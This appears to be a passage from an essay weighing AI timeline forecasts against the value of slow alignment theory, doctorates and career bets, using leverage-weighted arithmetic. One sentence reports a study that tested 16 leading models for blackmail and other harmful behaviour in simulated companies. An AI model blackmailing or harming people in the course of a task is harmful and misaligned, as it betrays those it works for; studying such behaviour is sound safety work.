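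A more serious problem is that METR's horizons may overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on those horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google, requiring 80% success. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio stayed the same, it would delay real-world abilities by only about a year and a half. But Naam also reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but if the gap kept widening, METR's trend could continue for years without AI being able to do most jobs.

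According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's newest tests asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing research directions takes similar judgement, which automatic checks do little to train.

A few months of fast progress can also mislead people. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought the forecast was much too conservative. In November the best public models were at 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in between.

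### How the sceptics' arguments have fared

Erdil argued in 2025 that current trends, extrapolated carefully, don't lead to full automation of remote work within a few years. People around the world earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate. But booms tend to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then its growth rate fell by a factor of ten.

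Erdil also estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million human brains. He expected AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaced, and thought building that much would take around 20 years.

The slowdown in revenue hasn't reached the leading AI companies. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts Anthropic's growth at tenfold a year for several years, but forecasts slower growth from now on. Erdil's doubts about AI speeding up its own development have fared worse. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold it back. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point within ten years, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR estimates a twofold speed-up in overall progress, so that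 forecast hasn't failed. But the process Erdil doubted does seem to have begun, and his view now depends on it stalling. His claim that AI agents do worse on long, messy work than narrow tests suggest has held up better, since Naam's figures show the same gap.

Benson-Tilsen argues, without relying on trends, that AGI needs several ideas that nobody has had yet, and that some of them will become visible only after people have found earlier ones. Suppose three ideas are missing and each takes eight years on average to find. If discoveries come at random, the chance of finding all three within ten years is 13%. If only one is missing, the chance is 71%. Having to find several ideas in order therefore makes early AGI much less likely, even if no single idea is especially hard to find. But if AI helped people find each idea four times as fast, the chance of finding all three would rise from 13%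 to 88%.

Much therefore depends on whether AI can contribute ideas. Its recent mathematical proofs suggest that it sometimes can, though it has also produced useless evaluation designs, a sign that it often can't. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that today's models lack some basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Those abilities could be one of Benson-Tilsen's missing ideas, unless companies can automate AI research without them.

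One reader of Benson-Tilsen's 2025 dialogue with Demski also doubted confident short timelines, but said that AI time horizons longer than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. METR's figure is now well past that range, though Naam would dispute that the tasks are realistic. Benson-Tilsen never accepted this test, and had said that working robots or AI managers of vending machines would not be a great surprise. Benson-Tilsen's view is therefore consistent with most of the past year's results, but hardly anything short of AGI could count against it.

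### What could delay AI for ten years

The cause of a long timeline affects what kind of AI people will have to align, and therefore which slow research would be useful.

#### An agreed slowdown

Governments or companies could choose to delay AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his plan wouldn't produce a long timeline, because adding eight years in steps of 90 days would take more than thirty generations of AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, could delay AI for much longer, but it hasn't become law and wouldn't bind China.

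Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks would end in a well-designed pause if the United States wanted one and approached China now. If there is a one-in-three chance that the United States will try, the chance of getting a pause this way is 5%, and the pause would still have to last to make timelines long.

A pause tends to preserve today's kind of AI, so it favours theory that people can test on existing models and slow work on those models, such as finding out how training shapes their goals. AI research assistants would also stop improving much, so people would still have to do the steps that current AI can't, and an early start would keep more of its value. A pause lasting decades would also leave time for human intelligence enhancement. This argument is weaker if secret or permitted work on algorithms continues, because that work could change the design of AI while large training runs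 were on hold.

#### A collapse in investment

AI spending may pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the analyst Dylan Patel discusses whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries. Such a crisis might cut off lending to AI companies or turn governments against them. However, the internet kept growing after the dot-com crash, so lost investment alone might delay AI by a few years rather than ten.

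If AI investment crashed, the data centres and models would still exist, so slow research on today's methods would remain relevant. But safety donors with money in AI companies could lose it just when their grantees needed it. This favours programmes that can survive on a few salaries, which is easier for theoretical work than for large experiments.

#### War or a shortage of chips

Ord points out that China may have invaded Taiwan by 2035, which would deprive the West of its biggest source of chips. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 even without a war, and thinks the shortage could slow AI progress more than people expect.

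Developers short of chips would look for more efficient designs, as in Jermyn's example, so AI could change more than it would in a pause. A war might also put Chinese companies or military programmes in the lead. Slow research would then be safer if it didn't rely on the details of today's models or on access to American companies. Building up alignment research in China is a good example, though a war would make it far harder.

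#### A missing idea

Timelines could also be long even if AI companies keep spending. Alexander suggests that AI might need a kind of continuous learning that written notes can't replace, or that it might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from.

This scenario favors agent foundations most, because a general theory should stay more useful than tools for today's models if AI's design changes. AI that lacks the missing idea may also be bad at inventing concepts, which would leave the hardest theoretical work to people. But the missing idea might only be an addition to language models, such as a better memory. Much of the work on today's models would then still be useful, and the general theory would have less of an advantage.

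People who expect rapid progress attribute most of the chance of a long timeline to deliberate delay or an outside shock, while sceptics attribute more of it to missing ideas and technical limits. So even if both plan for long timelines, a researcher who expects rapid progress could sensibly study existing models while a sceptic works on general theory.

### How much probability is left after 2036

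The next table estimates how much probability each forecast puts on dates after 2036. The estimates for Ord, Erdil and Alexander assume that probability accumulates evenly between the dates they gave. The estimate for Greenblatt assumes that the remaining probability keeps halving every five years.

| Forecast | Milestone | Left after 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 55% |
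| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | about 60% |
| Alexander | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | about 45% |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | about 25% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at nearly everything | 24% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | under 17% |

Kokotajlo's last figure is also an estimate. His earlier forecast put 72% of the probability after January 2029, and a third of that after January 2037. He now puts less than 50% after 2028, so the same proportion would leave at most about 17% after January 2037. Halstead's August forecast is similar, with a 20% chance that even automated coding arrives after January 2035. It predates METR's assessment, but coding is also the easiest of these milestones to reach. If the rapid view leaves about 10% for technical delays and unknown obstacles,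 adding a 5% chance of a lasting slowdown brings the total chance of long timelines to roughly 15%.

Among the sceptics, Erdil's 60% is probably too high for transformative AI, because AI could take over or transform science before it automates every job. Ord's 55% uses the right milestone, but it predates November's evidence and might be lower now. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast implies at least 90%, but it gives very little weight to current methods being enough, which is harder to justify after the past year.

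A reasonable estimate of the chance that transformative AI is more than ten years away therefore ranges from about 15% on the rapid view to about 55% on the sceptical one.

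## How probability, leverage and research delay combine

Even after a researcher settles on a figure between 15% and 55% for the chance of long timelines, the choice of project also depends on how much people can achieve in each period and when the project would be ready. Levin's method of reweighting periods combines probability with leverage, but accounting for research delay requires another step.

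### When people make the important decisions

In a post for Multiplier, a newsletter from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, Levin weights periods by the importance of the decisions people make in them, because those decisions come both before and after any AI milestone. People have probably made some already. Others, such as how to use very capable AI to improve civilisation, will come only if people get past the worst dangers.

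The important period is therefore later than a forecast of AI's abilities would suggest. According to Levin, Greenblatt sees an even chance that AI will fully automate its own research by March 2031. But when dividing importance between periods, Greenblatt endorsed shares that give only 40% to the years before 2033. The table shows how Levin's leverage multipliers change those shares.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted weight |
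|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Levin admits that the multipliers may be "totally wrong". Levin crudely adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question, which Coefficient Giving asked its own staff in a 2024 survey. Levin thinks the arguments for a steeper tilt toward early worlds are about as good as those for a gentler one. Someone who thinks early worlds are nearly lost, as Benson-Tilsen does, would give later worlds the larger multipliers.

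### A fast project and a slow one

Levin applies the weights to a career decision. The same arithmetic works for research, but Levin doesn't make that extension, and the two projects here are hypothetical.

The fast project is a test of current models. It is worth 1 unit in each period before 2033 and r units from 2033 on, where r measures how well its results transfer to later periods. The slow project is a theory that takes six years to develop, starting in January 2027. It is worth nothing before 2033 and m units from then on. Because the theory may fail, m is an expected value, so a one-in-ten chance of a theory worth 30 units gives m = 3.

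Let E be the total weight on the periods before 2033 and L the total weight on the later ones. Then

value of the fast project = E + rL

value of the slow project = mL

Dividing both by L shows that the slow project is better if

m > r + E/L

Greenblatt's unadjusted shares are 40% for E and 60% for L. If the test keeps all its value (r = 1), the theory has to be worth more than about 1.7 times as much as the test (1 + 40/60).

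The newest forecasts are a reason to give late periods less weight. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the probability of full automation of AI research before 2029 at a little under 30%, nearly double his earlier 15%, though he warned that such guesses were unstable. Mowshowitz is less confident than Lifland and colleagues that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. He gives it a bit less than an even chance, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

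Suppose the chance of such AI before 2029 is now 70%. If the period's share of the importance is again half that chance, 35% of the importance falls before 2029. The last three rows of the table use this 35% with invented shares of 30%, 15% and 20% for the other periods.

| Weights | E | L | Value of m needed if r = 1 | Value of m needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's shares | 40% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
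| Greenblatt's shares, Levin's multipliers | 68% | 32% | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Greenblatt's shares, multipliers reversed | 18% | 82% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Newer shares | 65% | 35% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Newer shares, Levin's multipliers | 86% | 14% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Newer shares, multipliers reversed | 36% | 64% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

When r is 1, the condition becomes m > 1/L. Ord's book had to satisfy the same rule, except that here a leverage-adjusted weight replaces the plain probability of finishing in time.

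These results depend more on leverage than on the forecasts. Reversing Levin's multipliers changes E/L by a factor of ten, from 2.1 to 0.21, while switching to the newer shares changes it only about threefold. Two people who share a forecast but differ about leverage can therefore disagree more about slow research than two people whose forecasts are years apart.

Modest errors in the multipliers can change a decision. If the first multiplier is k and the last is 1/k, with Greenblatt's shares and r = 1 unchanged, a theory with m = 2 falls behind the test once k passes about 1.5. With m = 5, it stays ahead until k reaches about 5.6. Hardly anyone could say with confidence whether k is above or below 1.5, so there is little basis for choosing between the fast project and a slow one that is only twice as good.

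### If the theory takes ten years

A theory that takes ten years instead of six would be ready in 2037. It would miss the 2033–2036 period, so only the last share would count. The next table keeps r at 1, and its last column gives the value of a theory finished in 2037 as a fraction of its value if finished in 2033.

| Weights | Value of m needed, ready in 2033 | Value of m needed, ready in 2037 | Value left after the delay |
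|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's shares | 1.7 | 2.5 | 67% |
| Greenblatt's shares, Levin's multipliers | 3.1 | 7.8 | 40% |
| Greenblatt's shares, multipliers reversed | 1.2 | 1.4 | 86% |
| Newer shares | 2.9 | 5.0 | 57% |
| Newer shares, Levin's multipliers | 7.2 | 23.5 | 31% |

The last column also shows how much quality is worth giving up for speed. A theorist who accepts Levin's multipliers and Greenblatt's shares should prefer a rough theory in 2033 to a complete one in 2037 if the rough one is worth more than 40% as much. Theorists who think early worlds are nearly lost have the strongest reasons to do slow research and the least reason to hurry it. They should wait for the complete theory unless the rough one is worth at least 86% as much.

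With the newer shares and Levin's multipliers, a ten-year theory needs to be worth 23.5 times as much as the test. A few theories might be worth that much, but one with a one-in-ten chance of success would need to be worth 235 times as much as the test if it worked, which seems hard to defend.

### One multiplier for every kind of work

These thresholds assume that the same multiplier applies to both projects. Levin bases the 1/3 on neglectedness and the difficulty of preparing for an unfamiliar world, but both reasons apply less to a general theory of agency. Researchers who enter the field in 2037 can't go back and do the first ten years of work on the theory, and the theory should depend less on how developers build AI.

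Suppose Levin's multipliers are right for the test, but the theory has a multiplier of 1 in every period. With Greenblatt's shares, the test is worth 45 + 25 + 20 + 13.3 = 103.3, and a theory ready in 2033 is worth 60m. To match the test, the theory needs to be only 1.7 times as good, instead of 3.1. If it is ready in 2037, it needs to be 2.6 times as good, instead of 7.8.

A multiplier of 1 is generous, because if AI systems become good at theory, people in 2037 may not need anyone to have done the first ten years of research. But the correction can be larger than the effect of the newer forecasts, and a researcher can at least ask whether somebody else could do a particular programme later and whether it would still apply if AI worked differently.

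### Decisions and arrival dates

Levin's shares suit a person who might contribute to any important decision, but they are less suitable for research that aims to prevent a takeover. Some of the 40% that falls after 2036 belongs to decisions about how to use AI well, and an alignment theory finished in 2037 can't undo a takeover that happened in 2031.

For this purpose, the date when AI becomes dangerous is a better guide. Suppose, harshly, that a theory is useless once AI can fully automate AI research. If the probability that remains after March 2031 halves every five years, Greenblatt's forecast implies about a 39% chance that this automation arrives in 2033 or later. A six-year theory then needs m to be at least 2.6 before any adjustment for leverage, compared with 1.7 using his shares of decision importance. The right figure is probably in between, because people might keep control of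 AI for some years after it automates research.

The same method can show how much a disagreement between forecasters matters. Patel reports that Erdil, who gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Kokotajlo, who gives more than 50%, agreed that the difference between them wasn't huge. Spreading Erdil's probability evenly between 2029 and his median of 2040 leaves about a 70% chance that it comes after 2032, while scaling down Kokotajlo's earlier forecast leaves at most about 26%. So the theory needs to be 1.4 times as good as the test on Erdil's view and at least 3.9 times as good on Kokotajlo's. This difference may not matter much to whether governments need a plan, since both forecasters think they do, but it could easily decide whether someone starts a six-year theory.

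### Why the field should do some of each

Everyone who used the formula and agreed on the numbers would pick the same project. That is a bad way to divide up a field, because each extra person on a project adds less than the one before. Benson-Tilsen's worry about funders who all back fast projects is an example of this problem.

Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule divides the value of an extra person by the total effort, so the best plan gives the last person on slow work the same value as the last person on fast work. If s is the share of effort that goes to slow work, this means

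mL/s = (E + rL)/(1 − s)

which gives

s = mL / (E + rL + mL)

On Levin's weights, with r = 1 and m = 1, about 24% of the effort should go to slow projects that would be ready in 2033. At m = 3.1, the break-even value from before, the share is exactly half. Break-even is therefore the point at which slow work and other work should get equal effort, not the point at which all effort should switch to slow work.

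Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results of such models. In the m = 1 case, if the value of one more person falls only with the square root of total effort, the best share for slow work drops from 24% to 9%. If it falls with the square of total effort, the share rises to 36%. The faster returns diminish, the more evenly the field should divide its effort, but slow work gets some share in every case.

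Only 1.3% of the technical staff on McAleese's list worked at organisations devoted to agent foundations. With Levin's weights, that share would be right under the logarithmic rule only if m were about 0.04 for a theory ready in 2033, or 0.1 for one ready in 2037. This is weaker evidence for expanding the area than it looks, because the rule exaggerates the value of very small efforts. It treats the first person as infinitely valuable, though a single theorist without a good idea may produce nothing. The list also leaves out independent researchers, and agent foundations isn't the only slow work. Levin, who considered all kinds of AI safety work, isn't sure that the field's split between timelines is far from the adjusted weights.

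Cotton-Barratt preferred separate efforts for early and late AI to a single strategy that tries to handle both. Mowshowitz thinks a plan for AI is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback when the crucial events come later. A single project can rarely meet both requirements, so dividing people between the two kinds of work is a practical way for the field to meet them.

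Cotton-Barratt's models also suggested that neither early nor late AI deserves priority by several orders of magnitude, so an exceptional project aimed at one will often beat a typical project aimed at the other. Most of the thresholds in the tables are consistent with this, since a factor of three or even seven is smaller than the differences people often claim between good and mediocre research.

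### Slow work that AI might finish

The formula gives the theory no value before 2033. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* disputes this, since AI systems might complete what people have started. Suppose a fraction f of the theory's value survives in the early periods. The theory is then worth mL + fmE, and, with weights that total 1, it beats the test if

m > (E + rL) / (L + fE)

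Charbel-Raphaël's guess that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful corresponds to f = 0.1. With r = 1, Levin's multipliers and Greenblatt's shares, the required m for a theory due in 2033 falls from 3.1 to 2.6. For a theory due in 2037, it falls from 7.8 to 4.6, or from 23.5 to 7.2 with the newer shares.

Keeping even a small fraction of the theory's value if AI arrives early therefore matters most to people who expect AI very soon. In that last case, late periods have only 4% of the weight, so keeping a tenth of the theory's value in the other 96% more than triples its total value. For these people, a ten-year programme is mainly a bet that AI will finish the work, and the chance that it will be ready by 2037 is a minor consideration, so they should judge the programme by how useful it will be half-finished.

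The lower thresholds do not help a programme whose main advantage was its early start, because the same AI systems would also reduce m.

### Work that changes the dates

The weights also stay fixed whatever the researchers do, although in reality some projects change them. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, respond to their own forecast by calling for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and the forecast no longer applies if anyone acts on that.

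Suppose a fast project finds evidence that persuades companies to slow down, which moves 5 percentage points of decision importance from before 2029 to after 2036. With Greenblatt's shares and Levin's multipliers, the slow project's break-even m would then fall from 3.1 to 2.6. Fast work can therefore complement slow work, because success in the next two years gives slow research more time to matter.

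The delay can also be worth more than either project's direct results. In the earlier examples, the moonshot raised the overall chance of success by about 0.17 points, while each point of probability moved from short timelines to long ones raised it by 0.45 or 0.6. A side effect that moved only 0.3 to 0.4 points of probability toward long timelines would therefore match the moonshot's contribution. These figures are invented, but they show why a comparison of projects should include even small effects on timelines. Alignment work could also cancel its own benefit if it helped a company release more capable models sooner and so moved the same amount of probability toward short timelines.

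### Counting the same advantage twice

Levin's method makes it easy to count danger twice. Someone who thinks early AI is especially dangerous will naturally say that a large share of the important decisions falls before 2029, and may then choose a high leverage multiplier for that period for the same reason.

Levin's stated reasons for the multipliers avoid the most obvious overlap. Greenblatt argued that early worlds have more leverage partly because they are riskier, whereas Levin cites only neglectedness and how much easier it is to prepare for a world like today's. But the multipliers came from a survey, and respondents may have been thinking about risk. If correcting for that changed the multipliers from 3 and 1/3 to 2 and 1/2, the break-even m on Greenblatt's shares would fall from 3.1 to 2.4.

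Neglectedness can also be counted twice, once in the multipliers and once in the estimate of m. For instance, the leverage figures in the opening example, which correspond to m = 5 and r = 0.5, were meant to be each project's full effect on the chance of takeover, so they already account for everyone else who would be working on the problem. With the newer shares and no multipliers, the theory is the better choice if m is above 2.4, and 5 is well above that. Adding Levin's multipliers raises the threshold to 6.7, which makes the theory the worse choice, but only because its value has been reduced twice to account for the same future researchers.

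Danger and neglectedness are also hard to separate. Forethought lists them as two reasons for short timelines to have more leverage, but expects late worlds to be safer partly because more people will have worked on the problem by then. More workers can make success so likely that little risk is left to remove, and they can also make an extra researcher more likely to only repeat what somebody else has done. A person who multiplies by 2 for danger and by 1.5 for neglectedness should be able to say which of these two effects each number stands for.

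Researchers can avoid the problem by dropping the multipliers, keeping plain probabilities for when AI arrives, and estimating each project's whole effect directly. A theorist, for example, would estimate how much a theory would lower the chance of takeover if AI arrived in 2030, and how much if it arrived in 2040. These effects are harder to guess than a general multiplier, but estimating them requires the theorist to specify who would use the theory in 2040 and what those people would have done without it.

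## Which researchers should bet on which timelines

The answer also depends on who is doing the work. Suppose an experienced engineer and a student of theory both give AI a 70% chance of arriving early. The engineer would contribute 10 units by preparing for early AI if it comes early, and 8 by preparing for late AI if it comes late. The student would contribute 1 and 6 units in the same two cases. For simplicity, suppose also that preparing for the wrong timeline achieves nothing.

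| | Aims at short timelines | Aims at long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 |
| Student of theory | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 |

The engineer should aim at short timelines and the student at long ones, even though they have the same beliefs about AI. The engineer should switch to long timelines only if the chance of early AI falls below 44%, and the student should switch to short ones only if it rises above 86%.

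At 95%, both would do more good by aiming at short timelines. But each extra person on the same kind of work adds less, so the field might still want some people to prepare for late AI. It should pick those who give up the least short-timeline work for each unit of long-timeline work, which economists call having a comparative advantage. To get 24 units of long-timeline work, the field could move three engineers and lose 30 units of short-timeline work, or move four students and lose 4. The students should do the long-timeline work, even though an engineer would be better at it.

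*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* turns this reasoning into an exercise for newcomers. They write down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the chance of disaster. Then they multiply each date's probability by that reduction and work toward the plan with the highest result. ("Argmax" means the option that scores highest.) The post also tells newcomers to consider what would happen if everybody did the exercise. One reader answered that if everyone did a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime, and machine learning researchers elsewhere would have less of it to engage with.

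### Career stage

People who give career advice rarely have numbers like these, so they go by career stage. Delaney thinks that staff at leading AI developers and people in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same forecast. kuhanj agrees that junior people have more reason to plan for long timelines than senior people do, but suspects that beginners could still find useful work in operations or communications if timelines were short. *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that people under 24 should typically concentrate on building skills, connections and credentials, while people over 30 should use the skills they have. Those aged 25 to 30 could do either.

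Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the reasoning in an interview the organisation recorded in May 2026. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. So a graduate may do better to gamble on AI taking a bit longer, despite the risk of being too late. Todd suggested aiming for the year when a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling leverage of work on AI.

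That isn't quite the right year, because a person's impact is their ability multiplied by their leverage. If all years are equally likely, it makes sense to aim later as long as ability grows fast enough to make up for the fall in leverage. If leverage falls by 20% a year, ability has to grow by 25% a year, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Becoming ten times as useful over ten years means growing by 26% a year, which only just justifies the wait. A hundredfold gain over the same period means growing by 58% a year, which easily justifies it.

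But Todd compared the graduate with someone who had already succeeded. If only one graduate in five becomes ten times as useful and the rest gain nothing, graduates become 2.8 times as useful on average, a gain of about 11% a year, and the graduate should plan for shorter timelines.

Career stage is also a poor guide to who should work on moonshots. A student training for a senior job in 2036 and a theorist beginning a ten-year research programme today are both betting on late AI, but only the theorist needs to be good at research already. An experienced theorist might contribute 2 units if AI comes early and 15 if it comes late. With a 70% chance of early AI, the expected contribution is 1.4 units from the early case and 4.5 from the late one, so this person should bet on long timelines despite being senior. Forethought advises people working directly against takeover to aim at the shorter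 end of two to ten years, which fits the engineer much better.

Experienced researchers can also bet on long timelines by training other people. In a list published by Forethought in March, Ord includes training others, doctorates and major career changes among the slow options that can be extremely valuable for the right people. A research group might have to choose between a brilliant newcomer who needs three to five years of study and an experienced person who can contribute now but won't improve much. Wentworth favours investing heavily in newcomers if AGI is more than about five years away, a longer threshold than the 18 months for research. On Ord's forecast, someone who needs the full five years has about an 80% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. On Greenblatt's forecast, they have about a 50% chance of finishing before AI research is fully automated.

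### Levin's master's degree

In the Multiplier post that introduced the leverage weights, Levin considers a student choosing between going straight into an entry-level job and spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The student would have no impact during the degree. From 2029 to 2036, they would have 40% more impact each year than if they had taken the job. After that, the degree would make no difference.

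If the student assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033, the options are equally valuable, because five years at 1.4 times the usual impact equal seven years at the usual impact. Levin prefers to count decision importance. The next table gives it in percentage points, first with Greenblatt's shares and then with Levin's adjustment for leverage.

| Weights | Cost of missing 2027–2028 | Gain in 2029–2036 | Result |
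|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's shares | 15 | 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18 | Take the degree |
| Adjusted for leverage | 44 | 0.4 × (24 + 19) = 17 | Start work |

Levin compares starting work to turning up at a fire immediately but with a less powerful hose. Levin is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's course and probably won't go back.

The result depends on how much extra weight the years before 2029 deserve. Levin multiplies them by 3, but any multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree the worse choice, since 15 × 1.2 = 18. Starting work would still be better if the right multiplier were 1.5, half of Levin's. With Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's impact to be worth taking.

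80,000 Hours is more favourable to training. In its guide, it calls a year spent becoming 30% more productive "probably a good deal", because it expects unusually valuable opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrives, or 4 to 15 years in total. If all those years matter equally, the year of training makes up for the lost work about four years and four months after it begins. Training is therefore slightly worse than working straight away at the short end of the range and better over the rest, unless the early years deserve extra weight.

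### Doctorates

A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, but Levin's calculation doesn't necessarily rule it out, because doctoral students do research and publish it as they train. The loss from doing a doctorate depends on how much less they contribute during it than they would have in a job.

Suppose a doctorate lasts from January 2027 to December 2030 and, like Levin's degree, makes no difference after 2036. If importance is spread evenly within 2029–2032, 27.5 points of Greenblatt's total fall during the doctorate and 32.5 fall afterward, while the student can still benefit from it. Levin's multiplier raises the 27.5 to 57.5 and leaves the 32.5 unchanged. The table shows how much the doctorate would have to raise the student's later impact.

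| Contribution during the doctorate, compared with a job | Increase needed, Greenblatt's shares | Increase needed, Levin's multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 177% |
| Half as much | 42% | 88% |
| 80% as much | 17% | 35% |

With Levin's multipliers, a student who spends four years on a supervisor's unrelated project would have to become almost three times as effective to justify the time. A student who does good alignment research throughout would have to become only 35% more effective. The multipliers double the increase needed, but the student's contribution during the doctorate changes it by a factor of five. This supports the advice in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* to think mostly about how well a particular doctorate suits a particular person.

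There are good reasons to expect PhD students to contribute little. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety, says that students wait months or years to find out whether a project worked, have too little computing power for many experiments, and often publish papers that have no effect. At a company, researchers hear about urgent problems as they arise and can put their own solutions into use. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* adds that today's best models, the most likely route to early AI, are harder to work on at a university.

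These complaints apply much less to theory. A student trying to define "goal" needs little computing power, and nobody expects the results to go into a product next year. Doctoral students are also free to try their own ideas and see them fail, and even the critic of doctorates thinks this is how people develop research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave argues that the alternatives are usually much worse at preparing people to lead research. But Gleave doesn't recommend a doctorate for most roles, and advises people who want to become excellent at experiments to join a strong team as a research engineer.

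A doctorate therefore suits the student in the example better than it suits the engineer. The student's other options may also be poor, because few organisations employ people to work on agent foundations. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that a doctorate is often better than independent research for people who have just finished a short training programme, partly because it gives them somewhere to develop a plan. But universities admit students on a fixed schedule. Someone who applies this winter would typically start in September 2027 and finish between 2030 and 2034.

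### What beginners can already do

The student's choice depends heavily on the guess that they could contribute only 1 unit if AI comes early. If they could contribute more than about 2.6 units, they should aim at short timelines too. Several readers of the argmax post thought newcomers underestimate how much they could contribute if AI comes early. One pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though most of them had a background in machine learning or AI.

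There is now more evidence about what beginners can do. Anthropic pays people to spend four months on safety research with close guidance from its staff. Applicants don't need a doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, and successful ones have come from mathematics and physics. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from their projects, and over 35% of past participants have joined the company full-time to work on safety. One project tested 16 leading models for blackmail and other harmful behaviour in simulated companies.

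So a mathematics student may have a better short-timeline option than they think. But Anthropic chooses who takes part, its researchers propose the projects, and each fellow gets about $15,000 of computing power a month. A student without that support would probably achieve less. Publishing is also an easy standard to meet. In the 2024 survey *MATS alumni impact analysis*, 68% of former participants in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong.

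AI tools might let a student do in months what used to take years of training, but they could also make beginners less useful. When MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, it found that AI was raising the standard people had to meet. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, and somebody then has to rewrite it. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

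If they are right, the student's 1 may be too high for someone who can only carry out other people's experiments. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, which favours a theorist with original ideas. These are impressions from interviews. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 predictions had held up, John Teichman's team replied that it hadn't formally checked, but that they seemed to have been right about the general direction.

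According to the interviews, organisations have money to hire junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them well. An engineer who spends one day a week supervising might therefore accomplish more than one who spends all five building tools, even if AI comes in three years, provided the junior researchers become useful within months.

### Convenient advice and comfortable bets

Career advice often matches what the adviser did or has to offer. The person who argued against doctorates had quit one, and a reader who defended them advertised their own university's doctoral programme in the same comment. Gleave had a great experience as a doctoral student. Anthropic's figures appear in a call for applications. A theorist who tells a student that agent foundations needs people may be right, but has an interest in saying so.

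Advice that goes against the adviser's interest deserves more weight. One example is Gleave's view that most roles don't require a doctorate. Another is the report by MATS, which trains junior researchers, that employers will want fewer junior people for routine work.

People can also mislead themselves. One reader of the argmax post described many conversations in which newcomers justified doing a doctorate by saying they would have almost no impact if AI came soon. The reader thought these newcomers greatly underestimated what they could do, especially outside research. A reader of the case against doctorates suspected that many people who think they want to do research really want to stay in a familiar university environment. Such people have a motive to underestimate the chance of early AI, and the argmax post warns against adjusting a forecast to justify a plan.

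The best protection is to test the estimate the plan depends on. The student in the example believes they could contribute only 1 unit if AI came early, so they should apply for a few jobs and fellowships before committing to a long bet. An offer from a good team would be strong evidence that 1 is too low. Because these positions are hard to get, a rejection would be weaker evidence that the estimate isn't too low.

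A long bet can be uncomfortable too. The same reader imagined someone who would have 8 times as much impact if AI came late but thought early AI was 7 times as likely as late AI. The long bet would have 14% more expected impact. But that person would have to spend years on work they expected to come too late, and a small loss of motivation would cancel the advantage.

### Changing bets

In the original example, the wrong bet was worth nothing. In practice, the student could do urgent work for three years and turn to theory if AI hadn't arrived. If x is what they could still contribute to late worlds after that delay, this plan is better than starting on theory now if

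0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × x > 1.8

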